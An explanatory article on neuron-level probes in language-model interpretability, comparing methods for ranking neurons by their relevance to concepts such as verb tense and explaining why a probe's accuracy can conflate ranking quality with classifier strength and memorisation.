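# Evaluating neuron-level probes: classification accuracy versus ranking quality

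## What is a neuron-level probe, and what does it mean to rank neurons?

A neuron-level probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a few of the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use these probes to find out which parts of a network carry information about which properties. The founding experiments date from about 2018 to 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards. "Neuron" and "ranking" each have two meanings in this literature, and the results are easy to misread if the meanings are confused.

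### Activations, concepts and probes

A language model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector. In the base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 and the subject of much of the early work, each layer's vector has 768 positions. Each position is a neuron, and the number in that position for a particular token is the neuron's activation. For example, the word "supported" in "The committee supported the plan" has 768 activations at layer 7. The same word has a somewhat different vector in another sentence, because the layers mix in information from the surrounding words.

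A concept is a labelled property of the input, such as the tense of a verb. To probe for tense, a researcher needs sentences in which a linguist or a tagging program has marked each verb as past or present. The researcher runs the model on these sentences and stores the activation vector at every verb with its label. Researchers usually leave out words that lack the property. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) did not test the word "pizza" for gender. The choice of examples also limits what a probe can distinguish. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) warns that if the data contrast politicians with random words, a neuron for politicians looks the same as a neuron for people in general.

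The probe itself is usually linear. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results, with a constant *b*:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₇₆₈*h*₇₆₈ + *b*

Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, turns the sum s into a probability that the verb is in the past tense, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) preferred a linear model in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* because a researcher can inspect its weights directly and treat them as a measure of each neuron's importance.

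The researcher then tests the probe on held-out data, meaning verbs not used in training, because a classifier may have memorised its training examples. Even a held-out score means little without a baseline. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) reports a probe that reached slightly over 65% accuracy on average for the grammatical attributes of Latin, where guessing the most common value every time would have scored 65%.

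A neuron-level probe is limited in how many neurons it can use. A *k*-sparse probe has at most *k* nonzero weights, so a 1-sparse probe for tense predicts from a single neuron. Using a probe that models each tense as a Gaussian distribution, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues could largely separate English past from present with only two of BERT's 768 neurons.

### Why look for individual neurons?

A probe that reads the whole vector can show that tense is predictable from those 768 numbers, but not whether the information is in three of them or all of them. Researchers want to know this partly to understand how networks organise what they learn, but also for practical reasons. Dalvi and colleagues mention compressing models by removing unimportant neurons, and reducing bias by finding the neurons responsible for attributes such as gender or race.

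The hope of controlling a model rests on experiments like those in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018), which describes a tense neuron in a network that translated English into Arabic. The neuron tended to take positive values on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative values on past-tense verbs such as "published". It also detected the irregular "held", so it was responding to more than the ending "-ed". But its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was only 0.56, and it was weakly positive on plural nouns like "videos", presumably because they end like third-person verbs.

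Bau and colleagues then overwrote the activation of the most predictive tense neuron in an English–Spanish model. The verb in the translation changed from past to present in 67% of cases and from present to past in 49%, with a modest loss of translation quality. Grammatical number and gender were harder to change, with success rates of 37% and 21% at best, even when the researchers changed five neurons at once. They conjecture that these properties are spread over more of the network than tense is.

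Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, observes that interpretability has largely moved from reading neurons directly to reading a second model trained on the first, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations through a larger set of units, few of them active at a time). Wilam argues for reading neurons directly because it requires no second trained model and because it identifies the model's own neurons, which an experimenter can then remove to test what they do. A neuron-level probe also identifies the model's own neurons, but the probe itself has to be trained.

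### Two meanings of "neuron"

*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), defines a neuron broadly, as a single dimension of the output of any network component. A layer of BERT therefore has 768 neurons, and one of its attention heads has 64. The BERT studies follow this usage.

Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" more narrowly. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind BERT and nearly all later language models, contains a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. In this narrower sense, a neuron is one of the numbers the nonlinear function outputs. The models they studied, from EleutherAI's Pythia family of research models, have between 12,288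 and 524,288 such neurons. Wilam and a survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), also use the narrower meaning.

The choice matters because the narrow meaning gives more reason to expect that a single neuron represents something. We could rotate the vector that passes from layer to layer, so that every coordinate became a mixture of the old ones, and the model would behave the same as long as we also rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect that one coordinate represents tense, rather than a direction that mixes all 768.

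The nonlinear function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes here affect what the network computes. In technical terms, MLP activations form a *privileged basis*.

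Gurnee and colleagues tested this on compound words such as "social security". The 50 best single neurons of a layer predicted the compound words better than the 50 best coordinates after a random mixing of the same activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that suffice to reproduce a behaviour with all other units fixed at their average. For subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's final output. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap.

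Neurons in the broad sense can still be informative, although the architecture gives less reason to expect information to be concentrated in a few of them. The two BERT coordinates that separate past from present are examples, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of 768 were enough, on average over many languages, to recover a reasonable amount of the grammatical information.

Even in an MLP, a neuron may not have a single meaning. A *monosemantic* neuron activates for exactly one concept, while a *polysemantic* neuron activates for several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that is active on "prime factors", "International Coven" and a long list of other unrelated word sequences. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.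 A concept can still be identified from several shared neurons together. Three polysemantic neurons in one layer each had high activations on "social security" and many other phrases, but the sum of the three separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other observed word combinations. A layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, if it represents no more concepts than it has neurons but the concepts lie along directions rotated relative to those neurons.

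Information about tense may therefore lie in a set of neurons, some of which predict tense poorly on their own, rather than in a single "tense neuron".

### Ranking the neurons, and the other kind of ranking

A neuron ranking orders all the neurons of a vector by their supposed importance for a concept. For *d* neurons, a ranking is a permutation of the numbers 1 to *d*, and its top-*k* set contains the first *k* entries. With five neurons and the ranking (3, 1, 5, 2, 4), the top-2 set is {3, 1}.

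Antverg and Belinkov describe the ideal ranking as one in which the top *k* neurons, for every *k*, contain more information about the concept than any other set of *k* neurons. This ranking is infeasible to find for BERT's 768 neurons, which can be ordered in 768! ways, a number with 1,885 digits. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose even ten of them. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of neurons grows.

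Even with faster computers, an ideal ranking, whose top *k* neurons are the best set of size *k* for every *k*, may not exist. The top-*k* sets of a ranking are nested, so the top 2 neurons always include the top 1, but the best sets may not be nested. Suppose neuron A follows tense fairly well, neuron B follows tense plus some disturbance, and neuron C follows only the disturbance. Alone, A is the best of the three and C is useless. But B minus C gives the tense exactly, so the best pair is {B, C}, and no ranking can have both A as its first neuron and {B, C} as its first two. Any ranking of these neurons is therefore a compromise between set sizes. Practical methods rank neurons by scores that are easy to compute, such as the size of each neuron's weight in a trained probe.

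"Ranking" can also mean ordering inputs by how strongly they activate one neuron. In a table of activations with one row per verb and one column per neuron, a neuron ranking orders the columns, while this second kind of ranking orders the rows by the values in a single column, from highest to lowest activation. Sajjad and colleagues call the first "neuron search", where one starts from a concept and looks for neurons, and the second "concept search", where one starts from a neuron and looks at the inputs that activate it most.

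AUROC, a common score for single neurons, measures how well a neuron's activations order inputs. For example, it can be the probability that a neuron activates more strongly on a randomly chosen past-tense verb than on a randomly chosen present-tense verb. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) includes AUROC, under the name AUC, among 18 measures that compare one neuron's activations over many inputs with the labels of a concept. A researcher can also compute the AUROC of every neuron and sort the neurons by it. Ranking quality, the subject of what follows, is a property of the order of the neurons rather than of how well any one neuron orders inputs.

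### The usual way to evaluate a ranking

Nobody has a list of the truly important neurons to check a ranking against, so researchers have relied on probes to judge it. In its common form the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe for the concept on all the neurons.
2. Rank the neurons from the trained probe, for instance by the size of their weights.
3. Keep the top *k* neurons and retrain the probe on these alone.
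4. Report the new probe's held-out accuracy as a measure of how good the ranking is.

Dalvi and colleagues used an early version of this method on a translation network, with parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) as the concepts. For English, a probe on all neurons reached 93.5% accuracy, and a probe retrained on the top-ranked tenth reached 89.1%. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) gradually enlarged the top-*k* set until its accuracy came close to the full probe's. In BERT, 400 of the 9,984 neurons across all layers gave 95.86% accuracy on the same kind of task, compared with 96.04% for the whole network.

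These numbers are weaker support for the rankings than they seem, because when Dalvi and colleagues retrained their English probe on the *bottom* tenth of the ranking, it still reached 80.6% accuracy. Accuracy depends both on which neurons the ranking supplies and on how well the classifier uses them, so we can't tell from a high score alone how much the ranking contributed.

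## How do the main methods rank neurons for a concept?

Ranking methods differ in two main ways. Some score each neuron by itself, while others account for the information the other neurons already provide. Methods also differ in whether they train a classifier to get the scores or compute them directly from activations and labels.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the concept is past tense, and half the verbs in the data are in the past tense and half in the present.

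- Neuron 1 averages 0 on present-tense verbs and 10 on past-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 20 within each tense.
- Neuron 2 averages 0 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.
- Neuron 3 is an exact copy of neuron 2.

Suppose also that the activations within each tense follow a normal distribution, and that neurons 1 and 2 fluctuate independently. The best cut-off classifies 60% of verbs correctly on neuron 1 and 84% on neuron 2. Neuron 1 does worse despite its larger gap between the tenses, because that gap is small compared with its fluctuations. Adding neuron 1 to neuron 2 raises accuracy to 85%, while adding neuron 3 leaves it at 84% because neuron 3 is a copy of neuron 2. A good ranking would therefore put neuron 2 or 3 first, neuron 1 second, and the remaining neuron last.

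### Scoring each neuron by itself

The simplest method, mean-difference ranking, scores each neuron by the absolute difference between its average activation on words with the concept and its average on words without it. The three neurons score 10, 2 and 2, so the least reliable one ranks first. The method ignores spread, so it works well only if the neurons' activations fluctuate by similar amounts.

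Antverg and Belinkov, who call this ranking Probeless, extended it to concepts with more than two labels by adding up the differences between all pairs of labels. A neuron that averages 0 on singular nouns, 1 on dual nouns and 3 on plural nouns scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The formula in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares the concept with all other words and keeps the sign of the difference. There, a neuron that is strongly negative on past-tense verbs, like the one in the English–Arabic translation network, would rank near the bottom for past tense.

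*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes an even simpler score, the size of a neuron's average activation on examples of the concept alone. Because this score has no comparison class, a neuron that activates strongly on every word ranks at the top.

The F-statistic corrects for spread. It divides the variance between the class averages by the variance within the classes. For two classes of equal size, with *n* words in all, averages *m*₀ and *m*₁ and a standard deviation *s* within each class, it is

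*F* = *n*(*m*₁ − *m*₀)² / (4*s*²)

With 200 verbs, neuron 1 scores 12.5 and neurons 2 and 3 score 200 each, which reverses the order. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a constant changes its mean difference but leaves F unchanged.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It equals H(*y*) − H(*y* | *h*), where H is entropy, *y* is the label and *h* is the activation. In the example, verb tense has one bit of uncertainty. Neuron 1's activation reduces it by about 0.04 bits and neuron 2's by about 0.49 bits.

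Mutual information can also detect differences between classes whose average activations are equal. For example, a neuron might be near 0 on present-tense verbs and near either −3 or +3, equally often, on past-tense verbs. Its mean difference and F-statistic are both about zero, but its activation still identifies the tense. A linear probe reading this neuron alone has only one cut-off, so it can identify at most half of the past-tense verbs without also misclassifying the present-tense ones. A high rank by mutual information therefore does not guarantee that a linear probe can use the neuron.

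Intersection over union, which Fan and colleagues take from work on explaining neurons, counts a neuron as active on a word if its activation exceeds a threshold, usually a percentile of the neuron's own activations. The score is the number of words on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number on which at least one of these is true. With each neuron's median as its threshold, neuron 1 scores 0.43 and neuron 2 scores 0.73. The score depends heavily on the threshold. If only the top 1% of activations count as active, no neuron can score above 0.02 for a concept that covers half the words.

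*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) avoids the threshold by using average precision, following a method from 2020. For each neuron, the procedure sorts the input sentences from highest to lowest activation. At each sentence that has the concept, it computes the share of sentences up to that point that have it, then averages these shares. If the two positive sentences in a list of five come first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The neurons with the highest average precision count as selective for the concept. Average precision depends only on the order of the activations, not their scale.

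Most of these scores take little time to compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that selecting neurons took 0.29 seconds by mean difference and 0.30 seconds by F-statistic. Choosing neurons at random took 0.26 seconds, so steps common to every method must have taken up nearly all of the time for those two. Mutual information took 32 seconds, because for continuous activations it has to be estimated from each data point's nearest neighbours.

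All of these methods always give neurons 2 and 3 equal scores, and all except the mean difference rank them as the top two, even though they carry the same information. All of the methods also score a neuron too low if it is useless alone but cancels a disturbance in another neuron.

### Ranking by the weights of a linear probe

A probe trained on all neurons at once can take such relations into account. Dalvi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the full activation vector and ranked the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. Training minimised

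−Σ log *P*(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|*w*| + λ₂ Σ*w*²

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The other two are penalties on the weights, with strengths λ₁ and λ₂. The penalty on absolute values is called L1 or lasso, the penalty on squares is called L2 or ridge, and the combination is called elastic net.

Without any penalty, the best weight for an independent, normally distributed neuron is its mean difference divided by its variance. In the example, that gives 10/400 = 0.025 for neuron 1 and 2/1 = 2 for neuron 2. Neuron 3 is a copy of neuron 2, so the probe predicts equally well with any pair of weights for the two that add up to 2.

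If two neurons are exact copies, the L1 penalty is the same for the weights (2, 0) and (1, 1), since the absolute values in each pair sum to 2. Training may therefore set either copy's weight to zero, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The L2 penalty is 4 for (2, 0) but only 2 for (1, 1), so the probe splits the weight evenly. An elastic net also splits the weight between exact copies, while its L1 part pushes the weights of uninformative neurons towards zero. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected networks to contain both single specialised neurons and groups that share a property.

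Splitting weight among identical neurons can also lower their rank. With 100 copies of neuron 2, each would get a weight of 0.02 and rank below neuron 1, although any one of them predicts tense much better. The scale of the activations also affects the ranking. If neurons 2 and 3 kept the same information but had activations 100 times larger, their weights would have to sum to 0.02, and neuron 1 would again come first. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training removes the scale problem. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that weight-based rankings would be less robust than rankings based on predictive performance because of correlated neurons, differences in variance and the choice of penalty.

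Somebody also has to choose the penalties. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of values for English parts of speech and settled on 10⁻⁵ for both, which lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. Raising λ₁ to 10⁻³ cut it to 82.8%. Durrani and colleagues found choosing by hand cumbersome and error-prone, so they automated the search with a score:

*S* = 0.5(*A*top − *A*bottom) − 0.5(*A*unpenalised − *A*penalised)

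*A*top is the trained probe's accuracy when it can read only the top fifth of its ranking, and *A*bottom is its accuracy when it can read only the bottom fifth. The second bracket is the accuracy lost because of the penalties. This search favours penalties that make the top neurons look much better than the bottom ones. Durrani and colleagues then compared top and bottom neurons on other data to show that their rankings were correct. The gap they found is weaker evidence for this because they had selected penalties that widen it.

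### From several labels to one ranking

For a concept with many labels, such as part of speech, a linear probe has a separate set of weights for each label, which must be combined into one ranking. To do this, Dalvi and colleagues sorted the neurons for each label by absolute weight and took the fewest that made up a small percentage of that label's total weight. They put these neurons first in the ranking, then repeatedly raised the percentage and added any new neurons below them until they reached 100%.

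Antverg and Belinkov observed that this procedure gives every label about the same number of places in the ranking, regardless of how many neurons matter for it. Suppose ten neurons matter for label A and two for label B. The first ten places then go to five neurons for A and five for B, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead averaged the absolute values of each neuron's weights over all labels and sorted by the result, which worked better in their early experiments.

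However, averaging can give a low rank to a neuron that specializes in one label. With 20 labels, a neuron with weight 4 for interjections and 0 for everything else has an average weight of 0.2, so it ranks below a neuron with weight 0.3 for every label. Because Antverg and Belinkov average the weights, "the linear ranking" in their experiments is not quite the same as the ranking of Dalvi and colleagues, though both use the same kind of probe.

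### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built their ranking from predictive performance, one neuron at a time. Their probe describes the activations of each label with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which consists of an average for every neuron and a covariance for every pair of neurons. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label *v* for an activation vector *h*:

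*p*(*v* | *h*) = *p*(*h* | *v*) *p*(*v*) / Σ *p*(*h* | *v*′) *p*(*v*′)

where *p*(*v*) is how common the label is and the sum runs over all labels *v*′. The selection works as follows:

1. Fit the Gaussians to the training data, using all 768 neurons.
2. Test each neuron alone on separate data and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct labels.
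3. Combine the chosen neuron with each of the other 767 in turn and keep the best addition.
4. Repeat until there are 50 neurons.

In the example, greedy selection first picks neuron 2 or its copy. It then picks neuron 1, because the other copy adds nothing. If it starts with neuron 2, the order is 2, 1, 3, and the first k neurons are the best set of size k for every k.

With most probes this procedure would be far too slow, because every candidate set needs a newly trained probe. Choosing the first neuron takes 768 probes, choosing the second takes 767, and choosing 50 takes more than 37,000 in total. The three-neuron example shows why a linear probe can't skip the retraining. With an L2 penalty, the probe for neurons 2 and 3 computes roughly *h*₂ + *h*₃ − 2 and predicts past tense when the result is positive. Without neuron 3 it computes *h*₂ − 2, which moves the cut-off on neuron 2 from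 1 to 2. Accuracy falls to 74%, although neuron 2 alone can give 84%.

A Gaussian needs to be trained only once to give a probe for every possible set of neurons, because its parameters for a set don't depend on the neurons outside it. For example, to get the distribution of neurons 5 and 90, we keep only their averages, their variances and the covariance between them, which are the same values we would compute from those two neurons alone.

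The method assumes that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to be true. They show two dimensions that carry information about grammatical number in Portuguese but don't look Gaussian together, and their method didn't select this pair. For 768 neurons, the model also has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances per label. The researchers added a Bayesian prior, which keeps the estimates usable when there are fewer examples than neurons.

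The Gaussian probe can use some patterns that a linear probe misses. It fits separate variances for each label, so it could use a neuron that is near 0 on present-tense verbs and near 3 or −3 on past-tense verbs. A neuron can therefore deserve a high place in a Gaussian ranking and still be of little help to a linear probe.

Greedy selection can also miss the best set because it never removes a neuron it has already selected. In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, it would select A first and miss the perfect pair {B, C}.

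Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) removed the Gaussian assumption in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*. They trained one linear probe on randomly chosen sets of neurons, setting the others to zero, so that its weights work reasonably well for any set. Greedy selection then uses this probe without retraining it. In one version, each neuron has its own learned probability of being in the set. In another, the procedure first draws the size of the set. The linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which every training step includes all the neurons.

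Across 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute in multilingual BERT, the new probes generally extracted more information from a given set of neurons than either the Gaussian or the ordinary linear probe. For English number, training took minutes at most, while retraining a probe for every set took hours. But a single set of weights can't be ideal for every set of neurons. For example, the right weight for neuron 2 is 2 when its copy is absent and 1 when it is present, but the shared probe uses the same weight in both cases.

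### Cutting down from all the neurons

Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed, starts with an elastic net probe trained on many neurons and removes neurons in stages. At each stage, it keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights and retrains the probe on these alone. Retraining lets the remaining weights adjust after other neurons are removed, which doesn't happen when neurons are ranked from a single trained probe. One run also produces neuron sets of many sizes, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend the method for comparing a wide range of *k*.

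The method can still choose a worse set of neurons when some are copies of each other. In the example, the first probe gives neurons 2 and 3, which are copies, weights of about 1 each and gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.025. The method therefore drops neuron 1 and keeps neurons 2 and 3 as its best pair, although neurons 1 and 2 would predict slightly better.

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues applied the other methods only to the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean difference. This keeps half of a layer's 2,048 neurons in the smallest Pythia model, but only one in sixteen in the largest. It could remove a neuron like neuron 2, whose difference is small but reliable, even if the F-statistic or a trained probe would have ranked it highly. Their comparison therefore covers ways of choosing among neurons that already rank well on mean difference.

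The table sorts the methods by the two questions at the start and gives the order each produces in the example.

| Method | Scores neurons alone or with others | Trains a classifier | Order in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Alone | No | 1, then 2 and 3 tied |
| F-statistic | Alone | No | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 |
| Mutual information | Alone | No | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 |
| Intersection over union | Alone | No | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 |
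| Average precision | Alone | No | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 |
| Weights with a weak L1 penalty | With others | Yes | Can be 2, 1, 3 |
| Weights with L2 or elastic net | With others | Yes | 2 and 3 tied, then 1 |
| Gaussian probe, greedy | With others | Yes | 2, 1, 3 |
| Adaptive thresholding | With others | Yes | 2 and 3 kept longest, 1 dropped first |

Greedy selection and adaptive thresholding are both heuristics. For small sets of neurons, an exact algorithm can prove that no other choice gives a lower training objective.

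### Newer rankings that change the model

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change a neuron's activation and measure the effect on the model's output, instead of measuring how well the neuron predicts a label.

*NEAT* (2025) starts from a list of words that represent the concept, such as hate-related terms. It feeds the model a vector for the concept, sets one MLP neuron at a time to zero, and ranks the neurons by how much this changes the likelihood of the listed words. It calculates this change by sending the layer's output straight to the model's final normalisation and word-prediction step, which leaves out any effect the neuron has through later layers.

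*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another input and measures the effect on the output. Patching every neuron is slow, so the procedure first estimates the effects from gradients (attribution patching) and shortlists 2,000 neurons per layer. It then patches only these and keeps the best 200. The score is the mean effect over the prompts plus one standard deviation. This is meant to favour neurons with high and consistent effects, but adding the standard deviation rewards inconsistency. A neuron with an effect of 1 on every prompt scores 1, while one with an effect of 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half scores 2.

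Gradients can also be used alone to rank neurons. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends them as a first step when there are many candidates, because they require few passes through the model. It warns that a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, and that later computation may cancel this effect.

None of these methods trains a classifier. They test neurons one at a time inside a working network, so the other neurons still influence the score. If the network could use either neuron 2 or neuron 3 to determine tense, switching off one of them might change little, and both would then rank low.

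### How localised did these methods find concepts to be?

Early studies used their rankings to ask whether a concept is encoded in a few neurons or many. Dalvi and colleagues counted how many top neurons held 25% of the weight for each label. In their translation networks, the count was only a couple for months of the year, fewer than ten for end-of-sentence markers and German postpositions, and several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They concluded that closed classes, which have a small, fixed set of members, are more localised than open ones.

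Durrani and colleagues found a similar pattern in four language models, including BERT and XLNet, a 2019 model of the same size. Probes needed fewer neurons for interjections than for nouns, and more for tasks that depend on sentence structure than for tasks about single words. To come within half a percentage point of full accuracy, a probe on BERT needed 400 neurons (4%) for parts of speech, 10% for dividing sentences into phrases, and 15% for a more detailed grammatical labelling. XLNet tended to have separate neurons for separate labels, whereas the top neurons in the other models served several labels.

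Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Across 36 languages, capturing a grammatical attribute took about 10 dimensions in fastText and about 35 in BERT. With two dimensions, fastText gave about twice as much information as BERT, but most of the gap had closed by 50 dimensions. In the Indic languages, however, BERT was already ahead at two dimensions.

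Comparisons within each study are more informative than the neuron counts themselves, which depend heavily on the method. When Durrani and colleagues allowed an accuracy loss of two percentage points instead of half a point, the number of BERT neurons needed fell from 400 to 250 for parts of speech, and from 1,500 to 698 for the detailed grammatical labelling. The count also depends on the probe's penalty. If two duplicate neurons encode tense, the count may be one with an L1 penalty but two with an L2 penalty.

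## Why can a probe be accurate when its neurons are badly chosen?

In early work on ranking neurons, Dalvi and colleagues used a linear probe both to rank neurons and to check the ranking, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues did the same with a Gaussian probe. In a 2022 ICLR paper, Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. A good classifier can score well even on badly chosen neurons, as can a mediocre classifier on excellent ones.

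### One score with two causes

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Two research groups each publish a ranking of the same neurons for past tense. The first group tests ranking A with probe L and reports an accuracy of 0.85. The second tests ranking B with probe M and reports 0.88. Ranking B looks better. Now suppose somebody runs the two missing tests:

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
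| Probe M | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Probe L | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Ranking A scores higher than ranking B by 0.04 with probe M and by 0.10 with probe L. B's published lead of 0.03 came entirely from its probe, since B was tested with M and A with L. On A's neurons, M scores 0.07 higher than L, and switching from A's neurons to B's lowers M's score by only 0.04. The two published scores alone aren't enough to separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking.

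The example is simple because A wins in both rows. If A won with probe L and B with probe M, neither ranking would be better in general. This can happen when B's top neurons carry information that M can use but L can't, for example if M is a Gaussian probe and L is a linear one.

Badly chosen neurons can still support an accurate probe because a layer usually holds information about the same concept in many places. Results from Dalvi and colleagues support this. For English parts of speech, they first kept the trained probe fixed and zeroed all but a tenth of the neurons. Accuracy was 69.8% with the top tenth of the ranking and 15.8% with the bottom tenth, which they took as proof that the ranking was correct. But the bottom neurons are by definition those with the smallest weights, so they could hardly affect this probe's predictions, whatever information they carried. When the researchers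 retrained the probe on each tenth, the gap shrank from 54 points to 8.5.

### Two classifiers and seven rankings

To separate the two causes, Antverg and Belinkov ran the missing tests on two models trained on many languages, M-BERT (multilingual BERT) and the later XLM-R. They tested 13 grammatical attributes, such as gender, tense and case, in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Not every language marks every attribute, so there were 52 pairs of language and attribute. They used activations from layers 2, 7 and 12, which made 156 configurations for each model.

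In each configuration, they combined the linear and the Gaussian probe with seven rankings: those from the linear, Gaussian and mean-difference methods, the reverse of each, and a random order. The mean-difference ranking favours neither probe because it doesn't come from either classifier. For each of the 14 combinations, they trained the probe on the first *k* neurons of the ranking, increasing *k* up to 150 of the 768 neurons.

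The accuracy curves fell into three patterns, and *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, names an example of each:

- In almost half of the configurations, such as Bulgarian definiteness at layer 7, all three rankings gave better results than the random order, and the random order gave better results than all three reversed rankings.
- In others, such as Hindi part of speech at layer 12, the Gaussian probe was so strong that, beyond a certain number of neurons, it was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own ranking.
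- In the rest, such as Russian animacy (whether a noun refers to something living) at layer 2, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it with a random or reversed ranking, even when the Gaussian probe had its own best neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov set their clustering algorithm to sort the configurations into three groups, so the number three is partly their choice, but the reversals don't depend on the grouping. In the Hindi case, a researcher could have shuffled the neurons, tested the shuffled order with a Gaussian probe, and appeared to improve on the linear method. XLM-R gave very similar results, and most configurations followed the same pattern in both models.

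Antverg and Belinkov explain the reversals by arguing that the Gaussian probe was memorising in Hindi, which the linear probe could not do, and that it failed in Russian because of the shape of the activations.

### Memorising words instead of reading the concept

A probe for part of speech can succeed even if the activations encode only which word is present. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". If a probe can identify the word "walk" from the activations, it only has to learn that "walk" goes with the label "verb", so it works as a lookup table for words.

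Dalvi and colleagues found that a lookup table that always chooses a word's most frequent part of speech is 91.6% accurate for English. That is only about two points below their probe on all the neurons of the translation network, and above the probe they retrained on the top tenth of those neurons.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe can memorise, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task keeps the words and the set of labels but gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. With 45 parts of speech, every "walk" might be labelled an adjective and every "the" a plural noun. The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researchers made them up afterwards. The probe has to learn them one word at a time, and it can only guess for words that were not in its training data.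 Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their results for English part of speech, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
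| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task. But the network with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this memorisation, but dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not do so reliably.

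Antverg and Belinkov applied the same test to their two probes. In every configuration, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one once the sets of neurons were large enough, regardless of which ranking was used to choose them. This is expected given the sizes of the two probes. For 150 neurons, a linear probe has 151 parameters per label, while a Gaussian probe has 11,475 (150 averages and 11,325 variances and covariances), about 76 times as many. The Gaussian probe can also draw curved boundaries between labels.

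Memorisation would also explain why the Gaussian probe won with badly ranked neurons in most of the part-of-speech configurations. Many words in that task are pronouns, determiners and other function words, which come from short, fixed lists. A probe that learns these lists gets many answers right. It needs neurons that tell words apart, and a random set may well contain enough of them.

However, a control task measures how well a probe can memorise, not how much it did memorise on the real task. The Gaussian probe's extra parameters let it use real information that a linear probe misses, such as a difference in variance between two labels. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust the Gaussian probe's advantage, but it doesn't measure how much of that advantage came from memorising.

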